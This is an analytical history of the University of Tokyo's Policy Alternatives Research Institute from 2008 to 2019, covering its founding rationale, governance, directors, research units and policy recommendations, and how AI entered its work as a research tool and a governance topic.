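# The University of Tokyo's Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI), 2008–2019

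## Why did the University of Tokyo set up a policy institute in 2008, and how was it meant to work?

The Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI) was the University of Tokyo's policy think tank. Its Japanese name, 政策ビジョン研究センター, means "Policy Vision Research Centre". It opened in July 2008, with a staff of seven, to turn research from across the university's faculties into proposals for government and the public. Its subjects included ageing, medicine, patents, aviation and the security of Northeast Asia. On 1 April 2019, it merged with the Integrated Research System for Sustainability Science (IR3S) to form the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) (University of Tokyo, 2019).

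### The plan behind it

University of Tokyo professors had long helped to make policy by sitting on government advisory councils. They did so as individuals, and the university itself had no part in their advice.

In 2004 Japan's national universities became separate corporations. Until then, laws and ordinances had fixed much of how the University of Tokyo ran. Afterwards it could rewrite its own rules and design bodies that it previously could not have set up. Its leaders called the change a "third founding", counting its establishment in 1877 and the post-war reform of 1949 as the first two.

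Hiroshi Komiyama, a chemical engineer who became president in 2005, set out what he meant to do with this freedom in the university's Action Plan (*アクション・プラン2005-2008*). He did not put the plan to a formal vote. He recalled in a University of Tokyo magazine that he had expected faculty meetings to force repeated concessions, so his vice-presidents suggested that he issue the plan as a personal "declaration of resolve". It therefore had the president's authority but not the faculties' formal consent, which matters because the institute was going to publish opinions on public policy.

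The 2005 plan mentioned the think tank in part of a single line, under a provisional name, as something to consider. In the next revision, the University of Tokyo (2006) gave it a separate item and specified that the centre should have an advanced capacity for making policy. The university explained its reasoning a year later, when it revised the plan again. It argued that because academics at a university research freely as individuals, ordinary policy advice should remain something they do outside the university, in a personal capacity. The university should take the initiative only where society was ignoring a problem that academics could foresee, or where a solution needed a mix of knowledge that existing organisations, each keeping to its own section, would not combine.

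According to the 2007 text, the university had the potential to be the largest and best think tank in Japan. The text also warned that a centre issuing policy proposals could hardly avoid disputes between political parties, and that if this went badly, the university itself might be drawn into politics. The university therefore promised only to start studying what form the centre should take. One option was to attach it to the Graduate School of Public Policy, which had opened in April 2004, and let students train on the job at the centre. In that case, the university wanted the centre to have very few permanent academics and to bring in a different mix of people for each problem, from inside and outside the university, for a fixed number of years.

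By the last revision, the University of Tokyo's *時代の先頭に立つ大学* (2008), the university had decided that the centre would belong to the whole university rather than the policy school, and would open in the first half of fiscal 2008 (April to September). The revision kept the 2007 argument for having a centre almost unchanged, but dropped the warning about party politics without explaining how the university had resolved that concern.

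The Tokyo Institute of Technology already had a university think tank under way by 2005, as *東京工業大学統合研究院における大学シンクタンク機能の創設と課題* (Shimoda and Ishikawa, 2005) describes. That institute had won government money to envision society and industry some years ahead, present that vision to the public, and then combine the university's knowledge to solve the problems that followed from it. PARI's aim of giving decision-makers policy options was closer to the work of government.

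### What Komiyama and Morita argued

Komiyama based his case for PARI on a description of Japan he was already using in public, as the country that meets problems first. He lectured on this to the Engineering Academy of Japan on 15 May 2008, two months before PARI opened, and the academy printed the talk as Komiyama (2009), *「課題先進国」日本*. He used the phrase again in PARI's 2008 introductory leaflet, where he listed the problems Japan would face before other countries: the global environment, medicine and social security, ageing and low birth rates, security in Asia, and crowded cities beside emptying regions. He argued that extending existing knowledge would not solve them. Since the University of Tokyo had first-rate researchers in all these fields, he wanted it to respond as an institution with a will of its own, and PARI to become a hub linking its faculties with one another and with research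 bodies abroad.

The unstated step is presumably that a country which meets a problem first has no other country to copy. Even if so, the list doesn't fit the Action Plan's test well. Japanese society had already noticed the problems of ageing and the environment by 2008, so they qualify only on the second ground, that no single ministry or discipline could deal with them alone.

Akira Morita, the founding director, complained instead in the leaflet that many policy arguments of the time lacked sufficient data or any scholarly basis. PARI's mission was to connect research in several fields, back it with adequate data, work it into a form that could improve actual conditions, and publish it as a set of options. He also wanted PARI to be a forum where outsiders could bring problems to the researchers.

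The two statements are compatible, but Komiyama wanted the university to act on large problems, while Morita promised only better evidence and a clearer view of the choices. Most of PARI's written rules follow Morita's statement.

PARI drew three functions from all this:

- It would publish policy options, both its own and ones drawn from research elsewhere in the university.
- It would use a network of disciplines to detect problems that no single field would find.
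- It would exchange ideas with ministries, companies, the media and non-profit groups.

These lasted. PARI's *Overview of the institute*, an English web page that carries the 2017 brochure, has them in nearly the same words.

### When it started

The university established PARI under the Office of the President on 8 July 2008 (Morita, 2008, *Message from the Former Director*). The 2008 revision of the Action Plan, published on 31 July, still describes the centre as a future project under a provisional name, most likely because the university had drafted the text before the opening.

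Work began later, apparently in October 2008. PARI's press release *一周年記念フォーラム開催について* (2009) counts the centre's first year from that month, and PARI held its anniversary forum on 28 October 2009. The five-year term of one of its research teams, on regenerative medicine, also began on 1 October 2008.

The public launch followed on 14 November 2008, with a forum to mark PARI's founding (*設立記念フォーラム*). According to the flyer, Komiyama and Morita were to open it, and five professors would then speak for twenty minutes each. Their subjects were security policy in Northeast Asia, the organisation of knowledge for innovation, the law on nuclear power, the crisis in the medical system, and urban and regional policy in Asia. Ichiro Sakata, a professor at PARI, was to sum up.

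The institute's English name was "Todai Policy Alternative Research Institute" on both the leaflet and the flyer. Todai is the common short form of the university's Japanese name. By the October 2009 press release, "Alternative" had become "Alternatives", which better suits an institute meant to offer more than one policy option.

### How the institute was built

PARI reported directly to the President's Office because, according to its leaflet, a centre inside one faculty would have struggled to bring in people from the others. The leaflet's organisation chart also includes the President's Office coordinating committee, which already oversaw the university's cross-faculty bodies, including IR3S. The education ministry's *東京大学における研究評価について*, a report on how the university evaluates research, describes this committee as a group of vice-presidents that decided whether such bodies should open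 or continue. In November 2010 the committee oversaw nineteen of these bodies, each on a three-year term.

The president appointed PARI's director, who ran the centre. A management committee consisted of the director, the full-time academics and five or six faculty delegates. It decided important management questions and had to approve the policy proposals that PARI issued.

In 2008 the delegates were Kazuhiko Oe from medicine, Makoto Gonokami and Yoichiro Matsumoto from engineering, Shinichi Fukuda from economics and Kiichi Fujiwara from law and politics. PARI's own staff of seven included only three academics (Morita, Sakata and the associate professor Susumu Nakajima), along with two specialist staff and two office workers. The faculties therefore had at least five seats and PARI had at most three, so the faculty delegates could block a proposal if they voted together.

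Seven people could not study ageing, nuclear law and Asian security by themselves, and nobody expected them to. The research belonged to "research units", teams on one policy subject each. PARI's full-time academics planned proposals and helped the units to coordinate, while professors who kept their posts in the faculties ran the units. A unit could come about in two ways:

1. PARI recruited a project that already existed in a faculty, such as commissioned research, which an outside client pays for, or an endowed chair, which a donor funds.
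2. PARI created a unit itself, for an important problem that society had not yet recognised but that researchers expected to arrive.

The first route was cheap and quick because the people and money were already in place. By October 2009 PARI had nine units. The unit on guardianship for older people with failing judgement had the intended mix of people. Ichiro Kai of the medical faculty led it, and its members included Morita and a law professor from the University of Tsukuba.

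However, a commissioned project studies what its client wants studied, so a think tank that recruits existing commissioned projects takes on the agenda of the clients who paid for them. The second route avoided this problem and was the only one aimed directly at the neglected problems that the Action Plan had used to justify a centre. It depended on seven people finding the time and the funds. The leaflet has no rule on how many units should be of this kind or on naming a unit's sponsors.

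### Two publishing rules, and whose voice it was

The leaflet has two rules for what the units published, each qualified by "in principle":

- Research and proposals go out in the name of the unit or of the person who heads it.
- A unit sets out several possible courses of action, with the merits and drawbacks of each on the basis of objective data, so that the information is of use in an actual decision.

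Together, these rules partly address the fear of 2007. If a unit signs its own proposal, a minister who dislikes it is in dispute with a few named professors rather than the university. A proposal that lays out choices is also harder to read as support for one party's programme. This reasoning is not in PARI's leaflet, but the rules make good sense as protection of that kind.

The rest of the design suggests that the university itself was meant to have a role in the proposals. The leaflet contrasts PARI with professors who advise as individuals, and presents offering policy options as a role for the University of Tokyo as a corporation. It adds that the centre will issue its own proposals alongside those of the units. A committee of faculty delegates, in a body answering to the president, had to approve proposals before they were issued. The leaflet does not make clear whether approval meant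 that the committee agreed with a proposal, which would make it close to the university's position, or only that the committee found it sound enough to publish, which would leave it as the work of some of the university's professors.

The people overlapped as well. By October 2009, two of the five delegates of 2008 were heading research units, Oe on the use of IT in medicine and Fujiwara on Northeast Asian security. Gonokami belonged to the unit on intellectual property, and Morita belonged to four units while directing the institute. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small organisation, and it probably helped to get the units started. But if the committee still had the same members a year later, some of them were judging their own teams' work.

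The leaflet uses the words "proposal" and "option" side by side, though they are somewhat at odds. A proposal normally recommends something, whereas a set of options with merits and drawbacks leaves the choice to somebody else. PARI promised both, and the words "in principle" left each unit free to decide how far to go in either direction.

PARI addressed the political half of the problem within its first year or so. The mission statement in its October 2009 press release commits the institute to pursuing possible policy options without being tied to any political position, wording that does not appear in the 2008 leaflet. The timing was delicate because a general election had just brought in a new government. PARI's newsletter, *Policy + alt* (2009), reports that members of parliament from both the Liberal Democratic Party and the Democratic Party joined the panel at the anniversary forum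 that month.

It remained unsettled whose name should appear on a proposal. In July 2009 the intellectual property unit published fifteen proposals on the patent system, which PARI's press release lists as joint work by the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University. Under the first publishing rule, they should have carried the name of the unit or of its head, Toshiya Watanabe. A patent official who read that description could reasonably have concluded that the two universities had taken a position.

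## Who led the institute, and how did it change between 2008 and 2019?

PARI had four directors in under eleven years, all from the group of professors who started it. Akira Morita was the first, and Ichiro Sakata, Kiichi Fujiwara and Hideaki Shiroyama each led it after him. The programme for the October 2009 anniversary forum, printed in PARI's press release, listed all four. Morita was to open the afternoon and Sakata was to present the institute's overall vision. Fujiwara was to speak on Northeast Asian security and Shiroyama on technology governance, meaning the rules and institutions by which a society manages a technology's risks and benefits.

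| Director | Field | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Akira Morita | Public administration | July 2008 to August 2010 |
| Hideaki Shiroyama | Public administration, science and technology policy | August 2010 to 2014 |
| Ichiro Sakata | Technology management | By June 2016, probably from 2014 |
| Kiichi Fujiwara | International politics | By September 2017, until the merger |

Only the first handover has a firm month, which comes from the university's campus bulletin of 27 May 2013. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's profile page, *Hideaki Shiroyama*, gives 2014 as the end of Shiroyama's term. That fits with his becoming head of the university's public policy school on 1 April 2014 (Shiroyama 2014, *Greetings from the Dean*). The table's dates for Sakata and Fujiwara come from messages they signed as director, so each may have started well before then.

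Former directors tended to stay at the institute. Morita became a senior fellow of PARI in 2010 and a project professor in 2012. In March 2019, Shiroyama was a vice director and Sakata sat on the management committee.

### What each director wanted

Shiroyama kept Morita's aims of better data and a clearer view of the choices, and explained why government now needed them. In his *Message from the Director 2010* (2010), he wrote that public anger over repeated disclosures of how policy was really made had opened up the process. Once people could see decisions being made, they began to ask what criteria lay behind them. Policymakers therefore needed evidence and some principle for putting one policy ahead of another. Shiroyama wanted PARI to develop a method for selecting and organising relevant information from many sources, then weighing each policy's benefits and risks in light of the institution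 making it and the surrounding technology and society.

Evidence alone can't set priorities, and Shiroyama left it to society to decide which benefits matter most. He told the campus bulletin in 2013 that PARI set out the options a decision needed, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and did not try to announce the best policy or cover every conceivable option. Doctors, manufacturers and patients see the same medical question differently, and he thought PARI should collect their views without forcing them to converge. His account is the clearest statement of the founding rule on options, although whoever decides which options are "needed" still has considerable influence over the result.

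His other theme was where research should begin. In a later *Message from the Director* (2012), he distinguished "seed-oriented" research, which starts from what researchers are already doing, from "need-oriented" research, in which PARI would find a pressing social need, work out its structure and then assemble a team from across the university. This resembles the founding leaflet's second way of creating a unit, in which PARI starts one itself. But that method was meant for problems society had not yet recognised, while Shiroyama was mostly talking about what society already wanted. A think tank that follows expressed demand could easily miss neglected problems, which were the Action Plan's first reason for having a think tank.

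Shiroyama also complained that researchers at the university who worked on the same problem had sometimes met for the first time on a government advisory council. Natural scientists were used to leading projects across disciplines, but social scientists rarely did. He recalled the university's president telling them in 2008, more or less, that the humanities side should pull itself together. He hoped PARI could become something like a humanities version of the office that connects university science with industry, for knowledge that is useful but can't be patented.

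Sakata, an engineering professor who had earlier made policy at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, was far more ambitious. His *Message from the Director* (2016) starts with the powers that science gave humanity in the twentieth century. He argued that capitalism and democracy had since shown their limits, as environmental damage, resource depletion and social division made the world less stable. His remedy was a "wisdom-driven society", in which people from different backgrounds respect one another and cooperate, and their wisdom drives the economy. He wrote that Japan had a historical obligation to lead the way, and he expected PARI to devise mechanisms to replace the current ones.

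He described no such mechanism, and it is hard to see how a ministry could choose a wisdom-driven society from a set of options. His practical plans were more modest. Research units were to mix people from fifteen listed fields, including artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and the arts. PARI would also provide a place for research in the Global Leader Program for Social Design and Management, a university programme that trained future leaders. Neither Morita nor Shiroyama had given PARI a part in teaching in their messages.

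Fujiwara was already familiar to newspaper readers, with a monthly column on world affairs in the *Asahi* and a weekly film review in the *Mainichi*. His *Message from the Director* (2017) takes up a question that the others had passed over, which is why a university, already full of researchers, should need a think tank at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. Academics write mainly for other academics, who can judge what is new. They have little reason to care how society uses the results.
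2. Teaching carries knowledge out of the university, but it goes out of date. Several decades after graduating, people can no longer rely on what they learned in class.
3. Research therefore needs another route to the public, and PARI provides one, mostly through policy proposals.

This is a good case for having another route, but it doesn't show that the university has to build it. Ministries and private think tanks can read academic papers too, and professors already sat on advisory councils, which Fujiwara does not mention. He makes a better point near the end of the message, that research becomes relevant only through constant contact between those who produce knowledge and those who use it. An outside body reading finished papers would be too late to influence the questions the researchers asked.

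Fujiwara also wrote of proposals that "should be implemented" and of a "concrete call for action", whereas Shiroyama refused to name a best policy. But Fujiwara too ended by saying that PARI's duty was to show new choices. The founding rule on options had not changed, and PARI's *Policy Research Units* page still includes it.

### From nine units to fourteen

In October 2009 PARI had eleven people on its own staff, up from seven at the founding, and nine research units:

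| Research unit | Head |
|---|---|
| Northeast Asian security | Kiichi Fujiwara, law and politics |
| Intellectual property and innovation | Toshiya Watanabe, Research Center for Advanced Science and Technology |
| Technology governance | Hideaki Shiroyama, law and politics |
| IT in medicine | Kazuhiko Oe, medicine |
| Regenerative medicine | Tsuyoshi Takato, university hospital |
| Life and medical ethics | Akira Akabayashi, medicine |
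| Aviation | Shinji Suzuki, engineering |
| Citizen guardianship | Ichiro Kai, medicine |
| Medical devices | Ryozo Hayashi, public policy school |

Five of the nine dealt with medicine or care. Most of the units were set up to run for three or five years, so some turnover was planned.

Shiroyama's second message gives the highest count: 14 units, three "research demonstration projects" and 92 researchers. It also lists 11 policy proposals released by then. The demonstration projects tried out ideas in practice; one, for instance, trained members of the public to act as guardians for older people. Even if all 92 researchers belonged to the University of Tokyo, they were only about one in forty of its 3,788 academics, but that was still a large number for an institute with about five full-time academics of its own.

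By May 2013 the bulletin listed 12 units. Six of the subjects from 2009 remained: intellectual property, medical devices, technology governance, security, aviation and regenerative medicine. Guardianship had become a demonstration project. Another demonstration project, on sharing medical information within a region, probably replaced the unit on IT in medicine. The ethics unit was gone. The new units included ones on complex risks, building public agreement, the health of company employees and the future of universities.

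The number of units changed little after about PARI's fifth year. *7 Key Research Areas*, a web page from the institute's last years, lists 13, two of them with end dates in 2017. It omits at least two units that appear in the 2019 staff list, on Northeast Asian security and on culture-based industries, so the true figure was probably a little higher. By then, PARI's medical units had moved from the regulation of new treatments towards health data and everyday life.

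### A permanent place in the university

PARI's second message from Shiroyama is dated 1 April 2012 at the top and 1 April 2010 at the bottom, and neither date fits the text. Shiroyama was not yet director in April 2010. He wrote that a little over four years had passed since 2008, but in April 2012 PARI was three months short of its fourth anniversary. He also described PARI as a University-wide centre, a standing body that belongs to no single faculty.

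The change of status came in April 2013, according to the May 2013 bulletin and PARI's own page on its organisation. The University of Tokyo's *平成24事業年度に係る業務の実績に関する報告書* (2013), its report on fiscal 2012, supports this date, since its organisation charts for fiscal 2011 and 2012 still place PARI under the President's Office. Shiroyama, or someone on his staff, most likely wrote or revised the message around the time of the change and left an old date on it. It is therefore safer to date the count of 14 units to 2012 or early 2013 than to April 2012 exactly.

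According to the same report, the President's Office coordinating committee reviewed each cross-faculty body in the last year of its term. After its reviews, the university decided to make PARI a University-wide centre and to move IR3S, the sustainability research body, into its institutes for advanced study. The two organisations, which later merged, left the President's Office on the same day. The bulletin announced them under a headline about the first new departments in ten years.

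The main benefit for PARI was time, because a body on a fixed term has to keep justifying its renewal. Shiroyama expected the new status to make the organisation more stable and longer research projects easier. He also wanted to extend PARI's network to universities and research bodies across Japan and, on particular themes, to private think tanks, a plan he called the "Thinknet". It reached at least the stage of a demonstration project, which appears beside his name in the 2019 staff list.

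A year earlier, in March 2012, PARI had moved to the Ito International Research Center, beside the university's Akamon gate. It had started on the agriculture faculty's Yayoi campus and moved to a medical faculty building in October 2008. The university had built the Ito center for international exchange and work with the public, which fit Shiroyama's description of PARI at the time as a "window to society".

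Leaving the President's Office presumably also took PARI out of the committee's review cycle. It continued to publish annual reports, the first of which came out in September 2011 and covered its first three years. In 2018, the year before the merger, it issued a self-evaluation report (*自己点検・評価報告書*). The university's lists of such reports, which go back to fiscal 2010, include no others for PARI.

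### Areas and people at the end

Before it gained the new status, PARI worked on three themes: medicine and ageing, science and energy, and international affairs and security. In 2013 it reorganised its research into five departments, including new ones for innovation systems and for universities and social systems.

PARI's later pages give different numbers of research areas. Sakata wrote of six main areas in 2016. The *7 Key Research Areas* page has seven in its title, says that PARI set up six in 2013, and lists five. The most likely explanation is that PARI added headings over the years without correcting the older text. Its *Policy Research Units* page has seven headings: the five departments of 2013, the Sustainable Development Goals (the United Nations' targets for 2030), and collaborative and sponsored research.

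PARI's *People* page, updated on 1 March 2019, lists seven regular academics below the directors: three professors, two associate professors and two assistant professors. One of the three professors, the chemist Kazuhito Hashimoto, was also president of the National Institute for Materials Science. Another 13 academics held "project" posts, which Japanese universities usually fill for a fixed term, and 14 more had their main posts elsewhere in the university. A month before the merger, six of those 14 belonged to IR3S. PARI deliberately kept its core small and left the units to employ their own staff.

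Most of the support staff were also attached to particular projects. The list gives a unit or subject for 17 of the 22, and eight of these worked at least partly for the unit on energy policy in East Asia. An institute staffed this way can grow without much money of its own, which mattered at a university whose government grant in fiscal 2013 was more than 15% below its 2004 level. But it shrinks when a project ends, and its balance of subjects depends heavily on which projects get funding.

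Several members had come from government. Hiroshi Naka, one of the core professors, had spent 35 years at the Ministry of Finance, including a posting as the World Bank's auditor general. Hisashi Yoshikawa had worked on energy and industry at the economy ministry, and Hiroshi Shibutake on airports at the transport ministry. They knew what an official could do with a proposal, which academics often have to guess. Three of the university's executive vice presidents also held posts at PARI, so the institute stayed close to the university's leadership after leaving the President's Office.

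The management committee had changed more than the staff. In 2008 the faculty delegates outnumbered PARI's academics. By March 2019 seven of the twelve members were listed under PARI titles and five under their faculties. Two of those five, Shiroyama and Sakata, were former directors of PARI. None of the twelve represented the medical faculty, which had supplied three of the nine unit heads in 2009. If the committee still had to approve proposals, as the founding rules required, the faculties could no longer block one by themselves.

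PARI also had an advisory board of five people from outside the university. Two were the chairmen of the building-products company LIXIL and of Fujitsu's research institute. The others were Tateo Arimoto, a professor of policy studies; Ayao Tsuge, who chaired a science exchange organisation; and Ryozo Nagai, the president of Jichi Medical University. Nagai had belonged to PARI's unit on IT in medicine in 2009.

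## What did its research units produce, and where did AI come in?

After the merger, IFI put online an archive list of PARI's main research outputs. It has 410 entries, including 213 papers, 60 working papers and 25 numbered policy recommendations from February 2009 to March 2019. Another 42 entries come from a website PARI ran after the March 2011 earthquake. The recommendations cover a wide range of subjects:

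| Subject | Recommendations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, universities and innovation | 7 | 2009–2019 |
| Ageing and medicine | 5 | 2009–2013 |
| Energy | 3 | 2009–2018 |
| Disasters and resilience | 3 | 2013–2018 |
| Aviation | 2 | 2014–2019 |
| Northeast Asian security | 1 | 2010 |
| Technology assessment | 1 | 2010 |
| Ocean policy | 1 | 2012 |
| Global health | 1 | 2016 |
| Financial system | 1 | 2019 |

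The list of 25 proposals is a selection. Shiroyama's message dated April 2012 counted 11 proposals, but only nine on the list are that old. If he actually wrote it in early 2013, the list is still one short. Some work is also counted twice, since two projects with the Council on Competitiveness-Nippon, an industry group, together account for four entries.

The papers are a weaker guide to PARI's policy work. PARI recruited existing projects and acquired their publications with them, so the list includes much of the ordinary research of the professors in its units, such as a method for removing radioactive caesium with cellulose nanofibres and nine instalments of Fujiwara's series on war films. Of the 60 working papers, 41 come from a single chair in intellectual asset management.

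### Fifteen proposals on patents

On 11 June 2009, the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University held a symposium in Kyoto titled *National Innovation System, Competition and Cooperation*, with PARI as its secretariat. The fifteen patent proposals have the same date, although PARI's October press release gives July.

Ten of them concern the patent system and how officials and courts run it. One would create a simple "provisional patent" for the results of basic research. Another would introduce the licence of right, under which a patent owner offers a licence to anyone who asks, usually in return for lower fees. Others would clarify when a court should order an infringer to stop, and have courts give more weight to the patent office's technical knowledge. The remaining five deal with international cooperation and how companies and universities use their patents.

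In November 2009, within months of PARI's fifteen proposals, the heads of the Japanese, American and European patent offices met users of the patent system in Kyoto. Earlier meetings of this kind had been for industry, and PARI's newsletter credited the proposals with bringing in universities for the first time. This is PARI's own account, but it is specific and consistent with the timing.

One proposal called for an Asian academic conference alongside the meetings of the Japanese, Chinese and Korean patent offices. According to the conference report, the two universities and the Intellectual Property Association of Japan held such a conference on the same day as the Kyoto meeting, with support from the education ministry and the patent office. This largely carried out the organisers' own recommendation, although the Kyoto meeting was a different meeting of patent offices from those named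 in the proposal.

The effect on patent law is harder to trace. In December 2009 a study group on the patent system published a report that also considered introducing the licence of right, but Britain and Germany already had such systems, so the group did not need PARI to suggest one. The Council for Science and Technology Policy's *第41回知的財産戦略専門調査会 議事録* (2009) shows that Watanabe, who headed PARI's intellectual property unit, also attended the government's expert panel on intellectual property strategy in January 2009. Even if an official had taken up one of his ideas, it would be hard to tell whether it came through PARI or through the panel.

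### Technology assessment: a proposal with options

Technology assessment is the early study of a technology's likely effects on society, with the findings reported to decision-makers. Shiroyama's technology governance unit, which PARI set up in December 2008, published a recommendation in December 2010 on how to establish technology assessment permanently in Japan.

The research behind it began before PARI, in a project at the university's public policy school that ran from October 2007 to March 2011 with money from a national programme on science and society. Tatsujiro Suzuki led the project until January 2010, when he joined the government's Atomic Energy Commission, and Shiroyama then took over.

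According to PARI's *Policy + alt vol. 17*, the unit argued that technology was changing faster than new policies could be made. It said Japan assessed technologies only piecemeal, in a way that neither met policymakers' needs nor earned public trust. It also said Japan lacked an overview of the problems and made too little allowance for uncertainty and for differences in values. As an example, the unit cited the government's recent public spending reviews, which had made decisions on research funding more open but had not ensured that people weighed a variety of aims.

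*Activities without Institutionalization*, by Shiroyama, Yoshizawa and colleagues, describes many earlier Japanese technology assessments in food, health care and energy that never led to a lasting institution. Shiroyama's final report on the project gives several reasons: ministries had no internal motive to make assessment routine in the 1970s, the results had no regular path into policymaking, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, took only a limited interest. By 2010 some people regarded technology assessment as an old idea that had failed, so the project promoted a "third generation" of it, partly to persuade them that its approach was new.

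The recommendation offered four ways forward:

- The government could create an assessment body.
- The government could set aside money for assessments by others.
- Individual research institutions could start doing assessments themselves.
- Countries could organise assessment internationally.

It went on to staffing, budgets and public participation.

PARI's rule called for several courses of action, each with its merits and drawbacks. The four options are real alternatives, since a national body and a funding line differ in cost and in who controls the work. But they are all ways to establish technology assessment, and they don't address whether Japan needs it. The newsletter's summary does not set out the drawbacks of each option, but it favours a network in which universities, companies and non-profit groups share the work, with one responsible body at the centre.

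The project's own trials suggest that such a network would be hard to run. It published nine assessment reports, on subjects including nanotechnology in medicine and food. But outside members put their main jobs first, some work arrived very late, and responsibility was sometimes unclear. The project never published its report on the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. An expert reviewer objected that much of it was no better than what weekly magazines printed, and that it did not identify which of its many possibilities were scientifically most likely. Nobody applied when the project invited young scientists to propose subjects and carry out assessments.

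The patent proposals, by contrast, each argue for a single course, such as introducing the licence of right, without offering an alternative. Watanabe published a working paper in 2010 on whether Japan should have provisional patent applications, but PARI had already recommended a provisional patent. Still, a patent official can act more easily on a one-line request than on a list of options, and of the two, only the patent proposals got a quick response.

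Shiroyama reported that six official documents reflected the technology assessment project's input, including advice from the Science Council of Japan and from the government's main science policy council. The project's lobbying may well have influenced these documents, but five of them predate PARI's published recommendation and the sixth appeared only nine days after it, so the recommendation itself can hardly have influenced them.

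By the end of the project, there were five more concrete options: a unit serving a Diet committee, one in the Cabinet Office, one in the Science Council, a funding line, and units inside research agencies. The international option had been dropped. No national assessment body was created during the project, and Shiroyama had not expected one in three and a half years. PARI instead started its own demonstration project on technology assessment, one of three demonstration projects that its *Policy + alt vol. 20* announced in 2011.

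The larger aim remained unmet. In August 2020 the Engineering Academy of Japan still saw no organised link between the Diet and academia. In March 2024 Keita Nakayama, writing in a Waseda University journal, treated a legal framework for technology assessment in Japan as something yet to be designed.

### After the 2011 earthquake

PARI responded quickly to the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. The first article on its recovery website, by Sakata, is dated 28 March. Later articles covered electricity shortages, land ownership, care for older people and the international law on releasing contaminated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Sakata also announced a trial version of a search system for links between companies, meant to help rebuild broken supply chains.

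The website was more a collection of expert opinion than a recovery plan. Some pieces came from outside organizations, and nine were essays by Fujiwara, including one on the Occupy Wall Street protests. PARI had promised options backed by data, which would have been hard to produce within three weeks of a disaster.

Shiroyama's articles on nuclear regulation led to longer work. In May 2011 he called for a review of the nuclear safety system, and in June he argued that the debate should start with safety standards. An October article covered the difficulties of carrying out reform. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in September 2012, but the archive list, which only records what PARI's members wrote, does not link them to the reform. Shiroyama kept writing about the unfinished parts of the reform, including the role of local governments. In 2015 he and Taketoshi Taniguchi, a professor at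 PARI, published a book on the accident and the governance of risks that affect one another.

### Ranking Japan's risks

The same interest in connected risks led PARI's complex risk unit to survey the dangers facing Japan as a whole. According to PARI's *National-Risk Landscape / Assessment* page, one aim of the survey was to encourage politicians and officials to manage risk across ministries.

For *Risk Landscape in Japan* (2014), Mikuniya, Taniguchi and colleagues expanded the list of 50 risks in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2013* to 101. In late March 2014, they asked respondents to score each risk for its likelihood over the next ten years and for its impact.

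The Forum could ask how likely an event was anywhere in the world. A national survey needed a different question, so the unit asked two: how likely Japan was to be affected, and how likely it was to be the source. It used the first score for likelihood, except for some risks with a high score as the source, where it used the second. Multiplying likelihood by impact gave this top ten:

1. A major earthquake
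2. Insecure energy supplies
3. Low birth rates and ageing
4. Conflict with neighbouring countries
5. A major tsunami
6. A large financial crisis
7. Failure to adapt to ageing
8. Political instability in neighbouring countries
9. The effects of population decline
10. The stability of relations with the United States

The exception greatly affects ageing's rank. Ageing had an impact score of 4.17, and its likelihood score was 4.05 with Japan as the source and 3.42 with Japan as the country affected. Multiplying impact by the first likelihood score gives about 16.9, which puts ageing third. Using the second gives about 14.3, which would put it outside the top ten.

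This doesn't mean that ageing was a minor problem. Japan was already ageing, so it made little sense to ask how likely the country was to be affected. The unit recognised the difficulty and planned to ask in the next survey whether the effects of such existing trends would grow or shrink.

Respondents saw ageing as largely domestic in origin, but they gave every geopolitical risk a higher likelihood score for its effect on Japan than for Japan's part in causing it. They also thought the country was relatively able to recover from economic shocks, but less able to recover from geopolitical ones. On technological risks, they rated the country's ability to adapt highly but the government's management poorly.

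Mikuniya and colleagues called the survey a trial, done in little time with very few respondents. The ranking is therefore best read as the opinion of a small group, and small differences in rank mean little. They planned to cut the list to 67 risks for a second survey. The draft report on that survey appeared in October 2014, and the final version is dated January 2015 in the archive list.

There is no clear sign that the government adopted the method. In February 2018 Taniguchi published a recommendation for a new institutional framework to handle catastrophic civil emergencies, so he evidently thought the existing one inadequate.

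### Advice to the G7

On 13 May 2016 Shiroyama, Yasushi Katsuma and Makiko Matsuo published recommendations to the G7 countries on rebuilding global health governance, the system by which states and international bodies jointly deal with health threats. The recommendations followed their 2015 study of the response to the Ebola epidemic. Shiroyama and Matsuo also contributed to a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet*, in which a Japanese working group made proposals for that year's G7 summit in Ise-Shima.

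The summit opened on 26 May, less than two weeks after PARI's recommendations appeared. Governments negotiate most of a summit's text in advance, so publication probably came too late to change much, though PARI may have passed on the ideas earlier. Matsuo was still following the subject in February 2019, when she gave a talk on how far reform had come since Ebola, according to STIG, a University of Tokyo programme on the governance of science and technology.

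The government continued to seek advice from individual members of PARI. In August 2018 Lully Miura, an assistant professor there, joined the prime minister's council on security and defence capabilities, according to PARI's English news page. Like Watanabe's seat on the intellectual property panel nine years earlier, the appointment let a PARI researcher advise ministers directly, but as an individual, which was the arrangement PARI had set out to improve on.

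### Artificial intelligence

AI was not among the risks PARI planned to include in its second survey. The proposed list had eleven technological risks, including cyberattacks, cryptocurrencies and the unexpected effects of big data.

PARI's researchers were already using AI as a tool, in work that did not treat it as a policy subject. The archive list includes papers from 2010 onward on predicting patent quality by computer analysis of the patents' text. Later papers used machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data, to find business partners and pick out promising research on solar cells.

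That changed in April 2016, when Watanabe published a proposal on intellectual property strategy for the age of connected devices, big data and AI. It is the only one of the 25 recommendations with AI in its title. It came from the unit that had written the patent proposals, so AI first entered PARI's recommendations as a new issue in its existing work on intellectual property.

AI was slow to spread as a subject at PARI. None of the institute's English news items from January to October 2017 were about AI. Of the 44 items from January 2018 to March 2019, two were, and both covered the same workshop, held on 12 May 2018, on the "appropriate distance" between humans and machines. The workshop dealt with robots, AI and human enhancement, meaning the use of technology to alter the body. Fifteen of the 44 items came from the security unit.

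The work gained more secure funding in April 2018, when a new research grant began. KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, lists the project, *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*, at ¥34.06 million over four fiscal years. Shiroyama led it from the public policy school. The grant also covered biotechnology, including gene editing, so only part of the money went to AI.

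Arisa Ema, who studied AI and society, was a project lecturer at PARI by fiscal 2018, according to the grant's annual report for that year. The "Ema, M." in the archive list is a different researcher, who wrote about the toxicity of nanomaterials.

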